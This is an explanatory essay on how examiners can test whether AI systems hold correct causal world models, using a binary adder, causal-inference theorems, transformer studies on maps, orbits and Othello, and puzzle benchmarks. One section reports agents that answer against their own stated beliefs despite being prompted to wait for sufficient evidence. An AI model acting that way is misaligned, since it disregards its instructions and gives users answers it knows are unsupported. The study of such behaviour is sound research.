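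An examiner can expose the wrong model by forcing G and H to 1, or by asking about Y just after B changes from 0 to 1 while A and C stay at 1. The carry comes from H before the change and from G afterwards. If each gate takes one step, G responds to B after one step, but H takes two because it depends on B through P, so both are briefly 1. An examiner who asked only about the settled values before and after the change would miss this overlap.

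Whether the mistake matters depends on what the system is for. An adder built with an XOR gate at Y would still get every sum right, as long as its users waited for it to settle. But a technician who relied on the wrong model would make mistakes about a circuit in which a fault kept G at 1.

*Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares two gearboxes, one with three gears and the other with five. Turning the crank has the same effect on the wheel in both, so data about the crank and the wheel can't show which box is which. A model fitted to those data may still predict very well, but its predictions may fail if somebody attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than any human could, or throws a switch that disconnects the gears.

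### Prediction without the direction of cause

The system with the XOR rule has every arrow in the causal graph right. A system can also predict perfectly with an arrow pointing the wrong way. Suppose a workshop has a fan and a warning light. Each is on half the time, and nine times in ten they are both on or both off. At least three causal graphs fit these facts, and they disagree about what happens if somebody switches on the fan or the light by hand:

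| Causal graph | Chance the light is on if somebody forces the fan on | Chance the fan is on if somebody forces the light on |
|---|---|---|
| The fan controls the light | 90% | 50% |
| The light controls the fan | 50% | 90% |
| A thermostat controls both | 50% | 50% |

A person who merely sees that the light is on should give the fan a 90% chance of being on, whichever graph is right. The three models are observationally equivalent. For any two variables, we can always find a model with the arrow in either direction, because we can write the probability of a pair of values in two ways:

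P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The first version corresponds to a model in which x affects y, and the second to one in which y affects x.

Adding a third variable doesn't always help. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) compares two chains that we can picture as three lamps in a row. In the first chain, a coin flip sets the left lamp, the middle lamp copies the left one, and the right lamp copies the middle one, with occasional errors in each copy. The second chain runs from right to left. If each link has the same error rate in both chains, they produce the same distribution of observations. With error rates of 10%, forcing the left lamp on gives the right lamp an 82% chance of being on in the first chain, but only 50% in the second.

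Observations can still rule out some graphs. If the left and right lamps both controlled the middle one and had no other connection, they would be independent. In either chain they are correlated, so an observer could reject this third graph without touching the lamps. Similarly, if the wheel of a gearbox responds only to the crank's current motion, the box probably doesn't contain a flywheel.

*Gears vs Behavior* also describes a correlation that failed when people relied on it. Almost a century of economic data showed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, which seemed to imply that a government could keep unemployment low by creating inflation. But when central banks pursued more inflation, people came to expect it and changed their behaviour, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high. The old data supported good predictions only as long as nobody intervened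 on inflation.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result about the gap between observations and interventions. It concerns *structural causal models*. Such a model has a rule for each observed variable, hidden background variables that also enter into the rules, and probabilities for the background variables. It determines the answers to questions at three layers, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining:

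1. Seeing: how common is recovery among patients who took a drug?
2. Doing: how common would recovery be if we gave everyone the drug?
3. Imagining: this patient took the drug and died. Would she have survived without it?

For a given model, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. If the second layer collapsed to the first, observations alone would determine the effect of every intervention. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, almost no structural causal model has a layer that collapses to a lower one.

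To define "almost every", models that agree on all third-layer statements are grouped together, and each group is a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points where any layer collapses form a set of Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume. A line on a page, for example, has measure zero because it has no area. If someone picked a model at random from any smooth distribution over this space, the probability of a collapse would be zero.

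An example by Bareinboim and colleagues shows how causal models can agree at one layer and differ at another. We can illustrate it with three hospitals that have identical records. Each hospital treats half its patients, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover.

| Hospital | Would recover if everyone were treated | Would recover if nobody were treated | Would a treated patient who died have survived untreated? |
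|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |
| Second | 3/4 | 1/2 | No |
| Third | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |

In the first hospital, the treatment does nothing. The second hospital has four equally common kinds of patient. Two kinds recover with or without treatment, one dies either way, and one recovers only with treatment. The doctors treat only the patients who die either way and one of the two kinds who recover either way, so they never treat anyone the treatment could save. In the third hospital, the treatment saves half of the patients and kills the other half.

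A randomised trial would show that the second hospital differs from the others, but no trial could distinguish the first from the third, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated.

The third layer sometimes collapses to the second, for example when one variable is a coin flip and the other always copies it. But the second never collapses to the first, a result that also appears in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). The lack of exceptions matters for the adder because circuits without internal randomness are exceptional, so a theorem about almost every model might not have applied to them.

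Correct answers about which variables usually occur together therefore can't establish that a system would be right about interventions. An examiner who wants to know whether it can predict the effects of interventions has to ask about them. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that people can still often learn causes from observations if they add assumptions, such as a partial causal graph. A language model's training data may also include reports of experiments as well as observations.

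### Different histories, same state

The theorem shows what data can leave undetermined, but it doesn't show which errors trained models make. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests for models that predict sequences, such as moves in a game. The tests assume a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

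The tests are easiest to understand with a single adder that works through a long sum column by column, using each carry as the next column's C. The adder only has to store the carry, which is 0 or 1, so it has two states.

- The compression test uses different histories that lead to the same state. After a column with the digits 1 and 1, the carry is 1. If the next column has the digits 1 and 0, the carry is 1 again. From either point, the same digits must produce the same results, so a system should treat the two histories alike.
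- The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. After a column with two 0s, the carry is 0. If the next column also has two 0s, its sum digit will be 0, whereas with a carry of 1 it would be 1. A system should know which continuations reveal the difference.

Vafa and colleagues proved that if a model's set of possible next moves is exactly right after every sequence of moves, the model must have recovered all the rules. But a model can get the next moves almost entirely right without tracking the state at all. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping disks into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes an illegal move only when it picks a full column. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of possible positions. Every move is legal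 in those positions, so the program would get a nearly perfect score on a test of whether its moves are legal.

The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn of a journey given its start and destination. They made three sets of training routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with distances altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. No pair of start and destination appeared in both training and testing.

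By the usual measures, all three models did very well. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of the test journeys. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same state treated alike | Real differences found | Predicted differences that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
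| Altered distances | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The researchers also reconstructed a map of Manhattan from each model's routes. The maps contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as the random-walk model made them. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so scattered errors alone didn't explain the flaws in the model's map.

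Some low scores may reflect the training data more than a failure to learn the streets. Shortest paths rarely include legal but roundabout turns, so a model trained on them may give such turns a probability below 1%, which the tests counted as rejecting them. But the shortest-path model also did badly on a practical task, in which researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one to simulate a detour. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours.

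Results for the board game Othello were similar. Two models scored about the same on the older tests, but the one trained on championship games failed both new tests, while the one trained on synthetic games did well. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games leave out many of the rules' consequences. Walker and Lyons's chess networks had the same weakness with random games.

Older language models also solved small seating puzzles without consistently tracking which arrangements were possible. Each puzzle involved three people and gave clues such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C". GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both only 21% of the time. None of the eight models tested scored above 53% on this measure. Newer models may do better.

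### A planetary model without a law of gravity

A model may contain knowledge that its usual task never requires. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models on one task and then examined what the models learned from a small amount of data about another.

They chose planetary orbits because of a well-known piece of history. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made their positions predictable. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity. The force between two bodies is proportional to

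m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The same law applies to cannonballs and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits very accurately. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than that of a program that just repeated the planet's last position.

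They then trained the model further to predict the force on a planet. An orbit reveals almost nothing about a light planet's own mass, so they supplied two true forces from each test system, which left only the distance to account for. Software then searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. Over five samples, it found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance.

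As a control, the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. The program predicted each force from the two most similar cases it had seen, and the same formula-search software recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples. This shows that the software was able to find the law, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the control received the variables that the transformer would have had to extract from the orbits.

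A smaller experiment tested the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions of a planet at 450 times, along with the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The models could surely have stated Newton's law, but they weren't told that the numbers were forces, so part of the difficulty was recognising which law to use.

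The Othello results from the same study are more mixed. After training on game records, a transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. The researchers then gave it small sets of game histories with random labels, using the same label for any two histories that led to the same board. A model that represents the board should extend a label from one history to others that lead to the same board. On this measure the trained transformer did no better than one with no Othello training (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at separating different boards. But the game records had taught it something useful about the board. After both transformers were trained to judge whether black or white had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time and the one with no earlier Othello training 75%.

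It may have learned just enough to find legal moves. When one of the networks was trained to draw the board, the board it drew was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one. The model with the XOR rule has the same kind of gap. The difference between OR and XOR never affects a settled adder, so training only on settled adders would not reward a system for learning it.

### Transformers that do represent force

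Lead researcher Keyon Vafa stressed in an MIT alumni article, *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), that the team had asked whether models had moved from prediction to understanding, not whether they could. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined whether models could make that move and found that small changes to the training made a large difference.

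The original transformer received each position coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and started with no information about which bins were next to each other. After training on 20 billion tokens, it had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit looked like a blurred cloud. This blurring makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

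Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training so that the networks learned to cope with their own mistakes. The networks now predicted orbits well but didn't represent forces precisely until the researchers limited each network to the two most recent positions.

Two positions are enough because of how Newtonian motion works. For a short time step,

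next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The two positions supply everything except the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network that sees a hundred earlier positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue along it.

To find out which method each network used, the researchers looked for quantities that they could read off its internal activity with a simple linear formula, called a probe. The scores below show how well the probes worked, with 1 for a perfect match:

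| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

The network that represented force more precisely made worse predictions, so ranking the two by accuracy would have favored the one that fitted ellipses. Fitting a curve to many points averages out errors, while calculating step by step from two points lets them build up.

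This result counters the claim that transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits, but it doesn't fully rebut the earlier study. Every orbit in the main dataset had the same central mass, so the networks couldn't learn how force depends on mass. The equation above also makes the probe's success less surprising, because the acceleration can be calculated from the two positions and the next one by adding and subtracting. And finding a quantity inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues had already raised this objection to probes, which is partly why they instead tested how a model adapts to a new task.

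Liu and colleagues agree that prediction is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. They speculate that a network that has learned Newton's law would also predict correctly in situations unlike any in its training, whereas one that fits ellipses would not. This is worth testing directly, for example by adding a second star, because the two networks should then differ in their predictions as well as in what a probe can find.

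### Can behaviour settle the matter?

If two systems can give the same answers with different models inside, one response is to make the internal model part of the definition of understanding. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets out four conditions for an agent to understand some property of a system, such as the adder's carry:

1. Part of the agent works as an adequate model of the system. For the adder, this could be a set of rules for the gates.
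2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, called bridge principles, connect the model to the system. Something in the agent has to correspond to G, for example, and something else to H.
4. The agent itself can use the model to work out the property.

The second condition rules out lookup tables. By Freeborn's compression measure, a hypothesis captures real structure only if describing it, plus whatever it fails to explain, takes less space than listing the data. The adder's five rules meet this standard for long sums because they replace an astronomically long list. The fourth condition bears on the orbit experiments. A probe that finds a force inside a network can be evidence about the network's model, but the probe is the researcher's tool, and the condition requires the network itself to use the information.

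Freeborn's conditions don't always require the right causal model. A model is adequate if it is good enough for its purpose, so the system with the XOR rule could understand the adder's sums. Freeborn reserves the term *causal understanding* for models that also track the effects of interventions, which the XOR rule doesn't do. Freeborn likewise holds that Kepler understood something about orbits and Newton understood more, so a network that fits ellipses to orbits has some understanding of them.

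On this view, deep learning systems often have a "fractured understanding". They capture real patterns, but in pieces that work locally and aren't derived from a few general principles. An orbit model that implies a different law of gravity for each sample fits this description well, but it is only one case.

The opposing view is that broader tests of behaviour are enough for practical purposes. A 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues gives two reasons to prefer behavioural tests, though it doesn't defend this view as a theory of understanding. The first is that researchers still have trouble interpreting the internals of large models, and what they find may not match how a model behaves on new data. The second is that a test of how a model adapts to new tasks resembles how people will use it. Even Freeborn's proposed check for memorisation is partly behavioural. The examiner changes things that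 shouldn't affect the answer, such as variable names, and sees whether the answer stays the same.

The adder is small enough that an examiner can tell from an AI system's answers which rules those answers follow. It has eight input combinations, and the examiner can leave each of P, G and H alone, force it to 0 or force it to 1, which gives 8 × 3³ = 216 situations. The correct model and the XOR model disagree about Y in 37 of them. An examiner who asked about every gate output in all 216 would catch any wrong rule for a gate, including the XOR mistake.

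A table with 216 rows could still pass. On the strong what-if account, there would be nothing more to find out about its understanding of these situations. Freeborn would reply that it has memorised them. The disagreement matters in practice only if somebody asks a question that the table doesn't cover, such as what would happen if an AND gate replaced the OR gate. A system that worked from rules could change one rule and answer, whereas the table would need new rows. A behavioural examiner can ask that question, so the existence of such a table is a reason to ask more varied questions rather than to look inside the system.

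The case for looking inside a system is stronger when an examiner can't test it in the situations that matter. Nobody can test a model of an economy under every policy, or a model of a reactor under every accident. Evidence about the system's internal model could help predict how it will behave in those cases, just as seeing the gears in a gearbox helps predict what a faster motor will do. But an examiner needs to know what to look for. Liu and colleagues could search for forces and ellipses because physicists had already discovered both, and the behavioural test in the earlier orbit study also compared the transformer with a known law. Neither method provides a correct model to check against when nobody yet understands the phenomenon.

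## Does a failed test show a lack of understanding?

Neither passing nor failing a test proves whether a system has the right causal model. Bieger and Thórisson warn that a system with very accurate models may give wrong answers because it can't reason from effects to causes, or because it can report only one outcome when several are possible. They advise examiners to allow for such weaknesses when designing a test, and to find the source of any failure.

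### What a system knows and what it shows

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does when asked to use that knowledge). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to AI. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin probably doesn't know Mandarin.

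Babies who drop their favourite toys may not expect them to fall, or they may simply have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore had babies watch puppet shows in which some objects floated without support. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they did expect things to fall.

Changing the method can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but they may have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

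Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that AI researchers readily suspect that a model passed a test without competence, but seldom that it failed despite having it. In one study, people beat language models at handling long nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models hadn't. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

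### Eight causes of failure

A wrong answer about the adder can have at least eight causes. An examiner can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time and asking again.

1. The question gives too little information. A program can list every state that fits the input information. If those states disagree about the answer, the examiner should add the missing fact or accept a probability.
2. The answer key is wrong. An examiner who took the key for the circuit with delays from the truth table would mark some correct answers as mistakes. A separately written simulation of the circuit would expose the error.
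3. The answer format is unfamiliar. A system may know that X will be 1 at time 1 but fail to write this as the triple (X, 1, 1). The examiner can ask for a plain sentence or offer a choice of two values, although a choice is easier to guess.
4. The system runs out of output or memory. The mistakes should then appear near the limit, and disappear when the examiner raises it or splits the question into parts.
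5. The system is sensitive to wording. Its answers then change when the examiner rephrases the question, as Claude 4 Sonnet's scores did on AutumnBench.
6. The system made a slip in a long calculation. Slips usually vary between attempts and become rarer when the calculation is shorter or the system can run code.
7. The system is weak at abduction. It uses a gate's rule correctly forwards but not backwards, even when only one backward answer is possible.
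8. The system has a wrong model. It makes the same mistake on short questions, in every format and wording, and one faulty rule predicts where the mistakes fall.

The last diagnosis needs its own evidence, because an examiner who has ruled out the other seven may have overlooked a ninth. For example, a system with the faulty carry model, which ignores H, should be wrong about Y only for the inputs 011 and 101. If the system also gets 000 wrong, the faulty carry model doesn't fully explain its errors.

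The answer format can affect whether a model shows even very simple knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether language models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". Hu and Frank showed a model both sentences and asked it to reply 1 or 2 to pick the better one. They also compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. Models often did better on the second test, because it didn't require an explicit judgement about grammar.

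A model can also have the relevant knowledge but fail a test because it does too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. It was given a passage about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model chose the jars as the thing that was too big when it used few repetitions, but correctly chose the glow sticks when it used more.

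### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers set off a public argument about several of these causes with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They chose four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily larger, and gave them to language models that had been trained to reason at length but had no tools.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

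The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities.

Lawsen (2025) argued that the test was at fault in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the researchers included such puzzles and marked models as failing them. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short to save space. In a small, preliminary test, Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and nearly all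 their answers were correct.

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those from their revised paper. They pointed out that most models had already failed on puzzles with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

The argument about output length is weaker. Listing the 255 moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, and the models could use 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40, whereas a model that had run out of space would have made correct moves until it stopped.

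An early mistake could still be an ordinary slip, but slips at a constant rate can't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. A model that makes one error every 40 moves on average has only about a 0.2% chance of completing 255 moves, but it would also solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time, so its error rate must have risen as the puzzle grew.

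### What later tests found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each size, and used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. The model reliably solved a River Crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 crossings. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The hardest puzzle had only five pairs and a boat for three.

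Gemini was asked to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more, which is evidence against output length being the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise tested only the Tower of Hanoi, because it can be solved with any number of disks.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes the system that completed the 20-disk puzzle by voting. Each call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, included the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move. The error rate per move hardly changed as disks were added. In two independent runs over the same 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong in both, so its errors were slips and not the result of a wrong rule.

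Supplying the strategy didn't help when a model had to list every move in one answer, and asking for a few moves at a time didn't help when the prompt gave no strategy. Even a model without special training in reasoning succeeded with the strategy, one move per call, and voting. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in keeping track of a long solution while applying the rule, although these results come from different models.

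Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They argue that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little understanding. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoided the problem of familiar puzzles by generating random circuits. Each circuit has many terms, and an XOR combines them all. A term is the AND of three variables chosen from twelve, with a switch that turns the term on or off. The model sees the terms found so far and 32 new examples of inputs and outputs, and has to name the three variables in the next term. To do this, it must:

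1. work out what the known terms contribute to each output,
2. cancel that contribution,
3. find the three variables that explain what remains.

A random guess is right one time in 220. The table shows how many questions two models answered correctly:

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
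| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code were server errors. The models wrote the programs themselves, so they must have known what to calculate. An examiner who saw only the scores they got without code could easily have concluded that they didn't understand the circuits.

The researchers also tested whether two small Qwen models could use a correct program without running it. They let the models solve one step with code, left the successful program in the conversation, and turned off code execution for the next step. Accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, about the same as guessing, so the models needed the program to be run for them. Similarly, the models in the Apple study did no better when they were told the method.

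### Agents that answer against their own beliefs

A system can also work out that it doesn't know the answer yet and then answer anyway. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies this in three small models that read both images and text. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift a cup or name its answer. If it has lifted two cups without finding the cylinder, it should lift another, because a guess would be right only half the time.

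Before each action, the agent writes a line listing the answers it still considers possible, such as "cups 2, 4". The researchers could calculate the exact posterior probability of each answer by discarding every hidden arrangement that conflicted with what the agent had seen. They counted the evidence as sufficient once one answer reached at least 95%. They could then check separately whether the agent had enough evidence, whether its stated belief was right and whether it acted on that belief.

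The agents were prompted to answer only when the evidence identified the answer. But when the evidence was insufficient and the agent itself had listed several remaining possibilities, the untrained models still answered on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the task.

The researchers then trained the models with rewards based on the posterior. They heavily penalized guessing between two cups, even if the guess was right, but barely penalized lifting another cup. The rewards did not depend on the line about beliefs. After training, the models answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of those turns.

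Across the three models and three sets of tasks, average accuracy was 26% for the original models, 29% when they also wrote down their beliefs, and 43% after training. The trained models did better because they waited for more evidence. With the same amount of evidence, they were no more accurate than the original models, and their stated beliefs didn't consistently improve. On visual puzzles that the training hadn't included, one model's accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, even though the share of turns on which its list of possible answers was exactly right fell from 77% to 69%.

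Many of the original failures therefore came from answering too soon, which the final score alone wouldn't have shown. But the agents also misread evidence. In the tabletop tasks, when a trained agent named a single possibility in its last line before answering, that possibility was correct only 57% of the time, or 70% when the evidence was sufficient. What the agent writes may also differ from whatever belief guides its actions. Examiners can still easily use the method by asking which answers are possible before asking for a final one.

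### A diagnosis on the adder

Suppose an examiner describes the settled adder, states that all input combinations are equally likely, and asks for Y when the inputs are 001, 010, 100 and 111. The system gets all four right. The examiner then asks it to work backward and give the probability that A is 1 if Y is 1. The system answers 1, but the correct answer is 3/4.

At least three explanations fit:

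- The system ignores H. As we have seen, such a system passes those four forward questions but answers 1 to the backward one.
- It has the right model but reports only the likeliest value of A, as if that value were certain.
- It has the right rules but can't use them backwards, so it guessed.

Three more questions distinguish them:

| Question | Correct answer | Ignores H | Reports only the likeliest value | Can't reason backwards |
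|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 1, C = 1. What is Y? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 0, B = 1, X = 0. What is C? | 1 | 1 | 1 | A guess |
| Y = 1. Could A be 0? | Yes | No | Yes | A guess |

A guess is right half the time, so the examiner should repeat the second question with all eight combinations of A, B and X. A system that guesses every time would get all eight right only once in 256 attempts, on average.

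If the system is guessing, the examiner can lead it through abduction by repeated deduction. The examiner asks for Y for each of the eight inputs, shows the system its answers, and asks how often A was 1 when there was a carry. A system that then reaches 3/4 knows enough about the circuit to answer the backward question, but either didn't think to search through the possible causes or couldn't do so without help.

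If a system answers correctly for all eight inputs and uses the same rules in both directions, a wrong rule can't explain its mistakes when reasoning backward. The system might still have memorised the truth table, so the examiner should also ask about a circuit with one gate changed.

### When hidden understanding explains nothing

Suppose a system gets the adder wrong in words and in tables, on questions about single gates, with more time, and with code. The claim that it understands the adder but can't show it then explains nothing, because that claim predicts exactly the same answers as the claim that the system doesn't understand the adder. An examiner could make the same excuse after any number of failures.

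The excuse made for the infants was better because it could have been proved wrong. If they failed because they couldn't control their hands well, a test that didn't involve their hands should have given a different result, and it did. If the excuse made for Nim had been right, he would have learned sign language, but he never did. An examiner who blames the answer format should likewise be able to name a format in which the system will succeed, and drop the excuse if the system fails there too.

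However, a system can fail a test despite having the competence being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small neural network that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network had developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered, and it did badly on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers. The evidence came from studying the inside of the network. If a system fails many different tests and there is no such evidence, the reasonable conclusion is that it lacks the knowledge, though a new way of asking could still overturn that conclusion.

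An examiner can give so much help that a success no longer shows understanding. If the examiner supplies all eight rows of the truth table and asks which ones have Y at 1, the system only has to read. Whether help is fair depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the system knows what each gate does, it is fair to help it search backwards. But tracing faults in real circuits requires searching backwards from a bad output, so if the system will be used for that, a failure to do it unaided should count against it.

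## Do prediction scores agree with other signs of understanding?

Thórisson and colleagues want examiners to test four abilities: predicting, achieving goals, explaining and re-creating. In practice, a system can do well on one and poorly on another, partly because each requires something the others don't. Testing prediction alone can therefore miss weaknesses in the other three.

### Reaching a goal

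Bieger and Thórisson build a goal test from a starting state, a goal, and a list of what the system can observe and control. They may also add constraints that must hold throughout the test. For example, suppose every variable of the adder starts at 0 and each gate takes one step to respond. The system observes C and controls A and B. It has to make X equal 1 at time 10 without ever letting G become 1.

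X at time 10 depends on P and C at time 9, and P at time 9 depends on A and B at time 8. If C stays at 0, P has to be 1, so the system should set exactly one of A and B to 1. If C stays at 1, P has to be 0, so the system must set both A and B to 0, because setting both to 1 would also make G 1. The system has to choose at time 8, before it sees the value of C at time 9. An opponent who controls C and can see P can therefore always win by making C equal to P at time 9.

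A system that can predict the effects of interventions has most of what it needs here. It can work out X for each of the four settings of A and B, then pick a setting that works. But it also has to think of searching through the settings and act in time.

A goal test can also require less knowledge than a prediction test. If C never changes during the test, a system can pass by memorising two instructions: when C is 0, set A to 1 and B to 0, and when C is 1, set both to 0. It needn't know anything about H or Y. The examiner can make this harder by asking for different combinations of X and Y, including one that no setting of A and B can produce, such as both outputs at 1 when C is 0. A system can also reach goals by luck. A program that pressed random keys reached 40% of AutumnBench's planning goals.

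### Explaining a result

An explanation has to pick out the causes that matter. Suppose A and B are 1, C is 0, and the examiner asks why Y is 1. A good answer is that A and B are both 1, which makes G 1. Listing the values of all eight variables would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the system knows which ones caused Y to be 1. Bieger and Thórisson want an explanation to include only the necessary and sufficient variables. They don't require fluent English, so a list of those variables would do.

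An examiner can check such a list by changing one value at a time. Changing A or B to 0 makes Y 0, while changing C leaves Y at 1, so the list should include A and B but not C.

This check fails when all three inputs are 1. The carry then comes through G, because P and H are both 0. If A switched to 0, the carry would come through H instead. Changing any one input leaves Y at 1, so by this check none of them seems to matter. A system that had learned only how Y depends on the inputs could predict Y perfectly and still be unable to explain how the carry is produced.

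Follow-up questions help show whether the system has memorised an explanation. The examiner can ask why G is 1 and then how the gate produces that value, or change the situation to one the system is unlikely to have read about. Bieger and Thórisson give the example of asking a tennis player how they would play in microgravity.

### Building a copy

In a re-creation test, the examiner supplies some parts and asks the system to build something that behaves in a given way. For example, the examiner might ask it to produce Y from A, B, C and P using three NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. One solution feeds A and B into the first gate, P and C into the second, and their outputs into the third. In a prediction question, the examiner names the variables to consider, but here the system has to work out the structure itself, and anything it leaves out will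 be missing from the result.

When a phenomenon is too large to build, a program that simulates it can be used instead. The examiner can start the program and the real system from the same states and compare what happens. In the strategy-game study, five language models wrote small simulations of the game, and only the strongest model predicted the effects of edits better as a result.

A copy can behave correctly with the wrong internal mechanism, as an adder with an XOR gate at Y does. If the task is to reproduce the mechanism as well as the sums, the examiner must also compare the copy with the original under interventions.

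### People who could run a factory but not predict it

The classic evidence that control and prediction come apart is a study of people by Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. In one of their tasks, participants managed a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to keep production at a target. The factory followed this rule:

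production = 2 × workers − previous production

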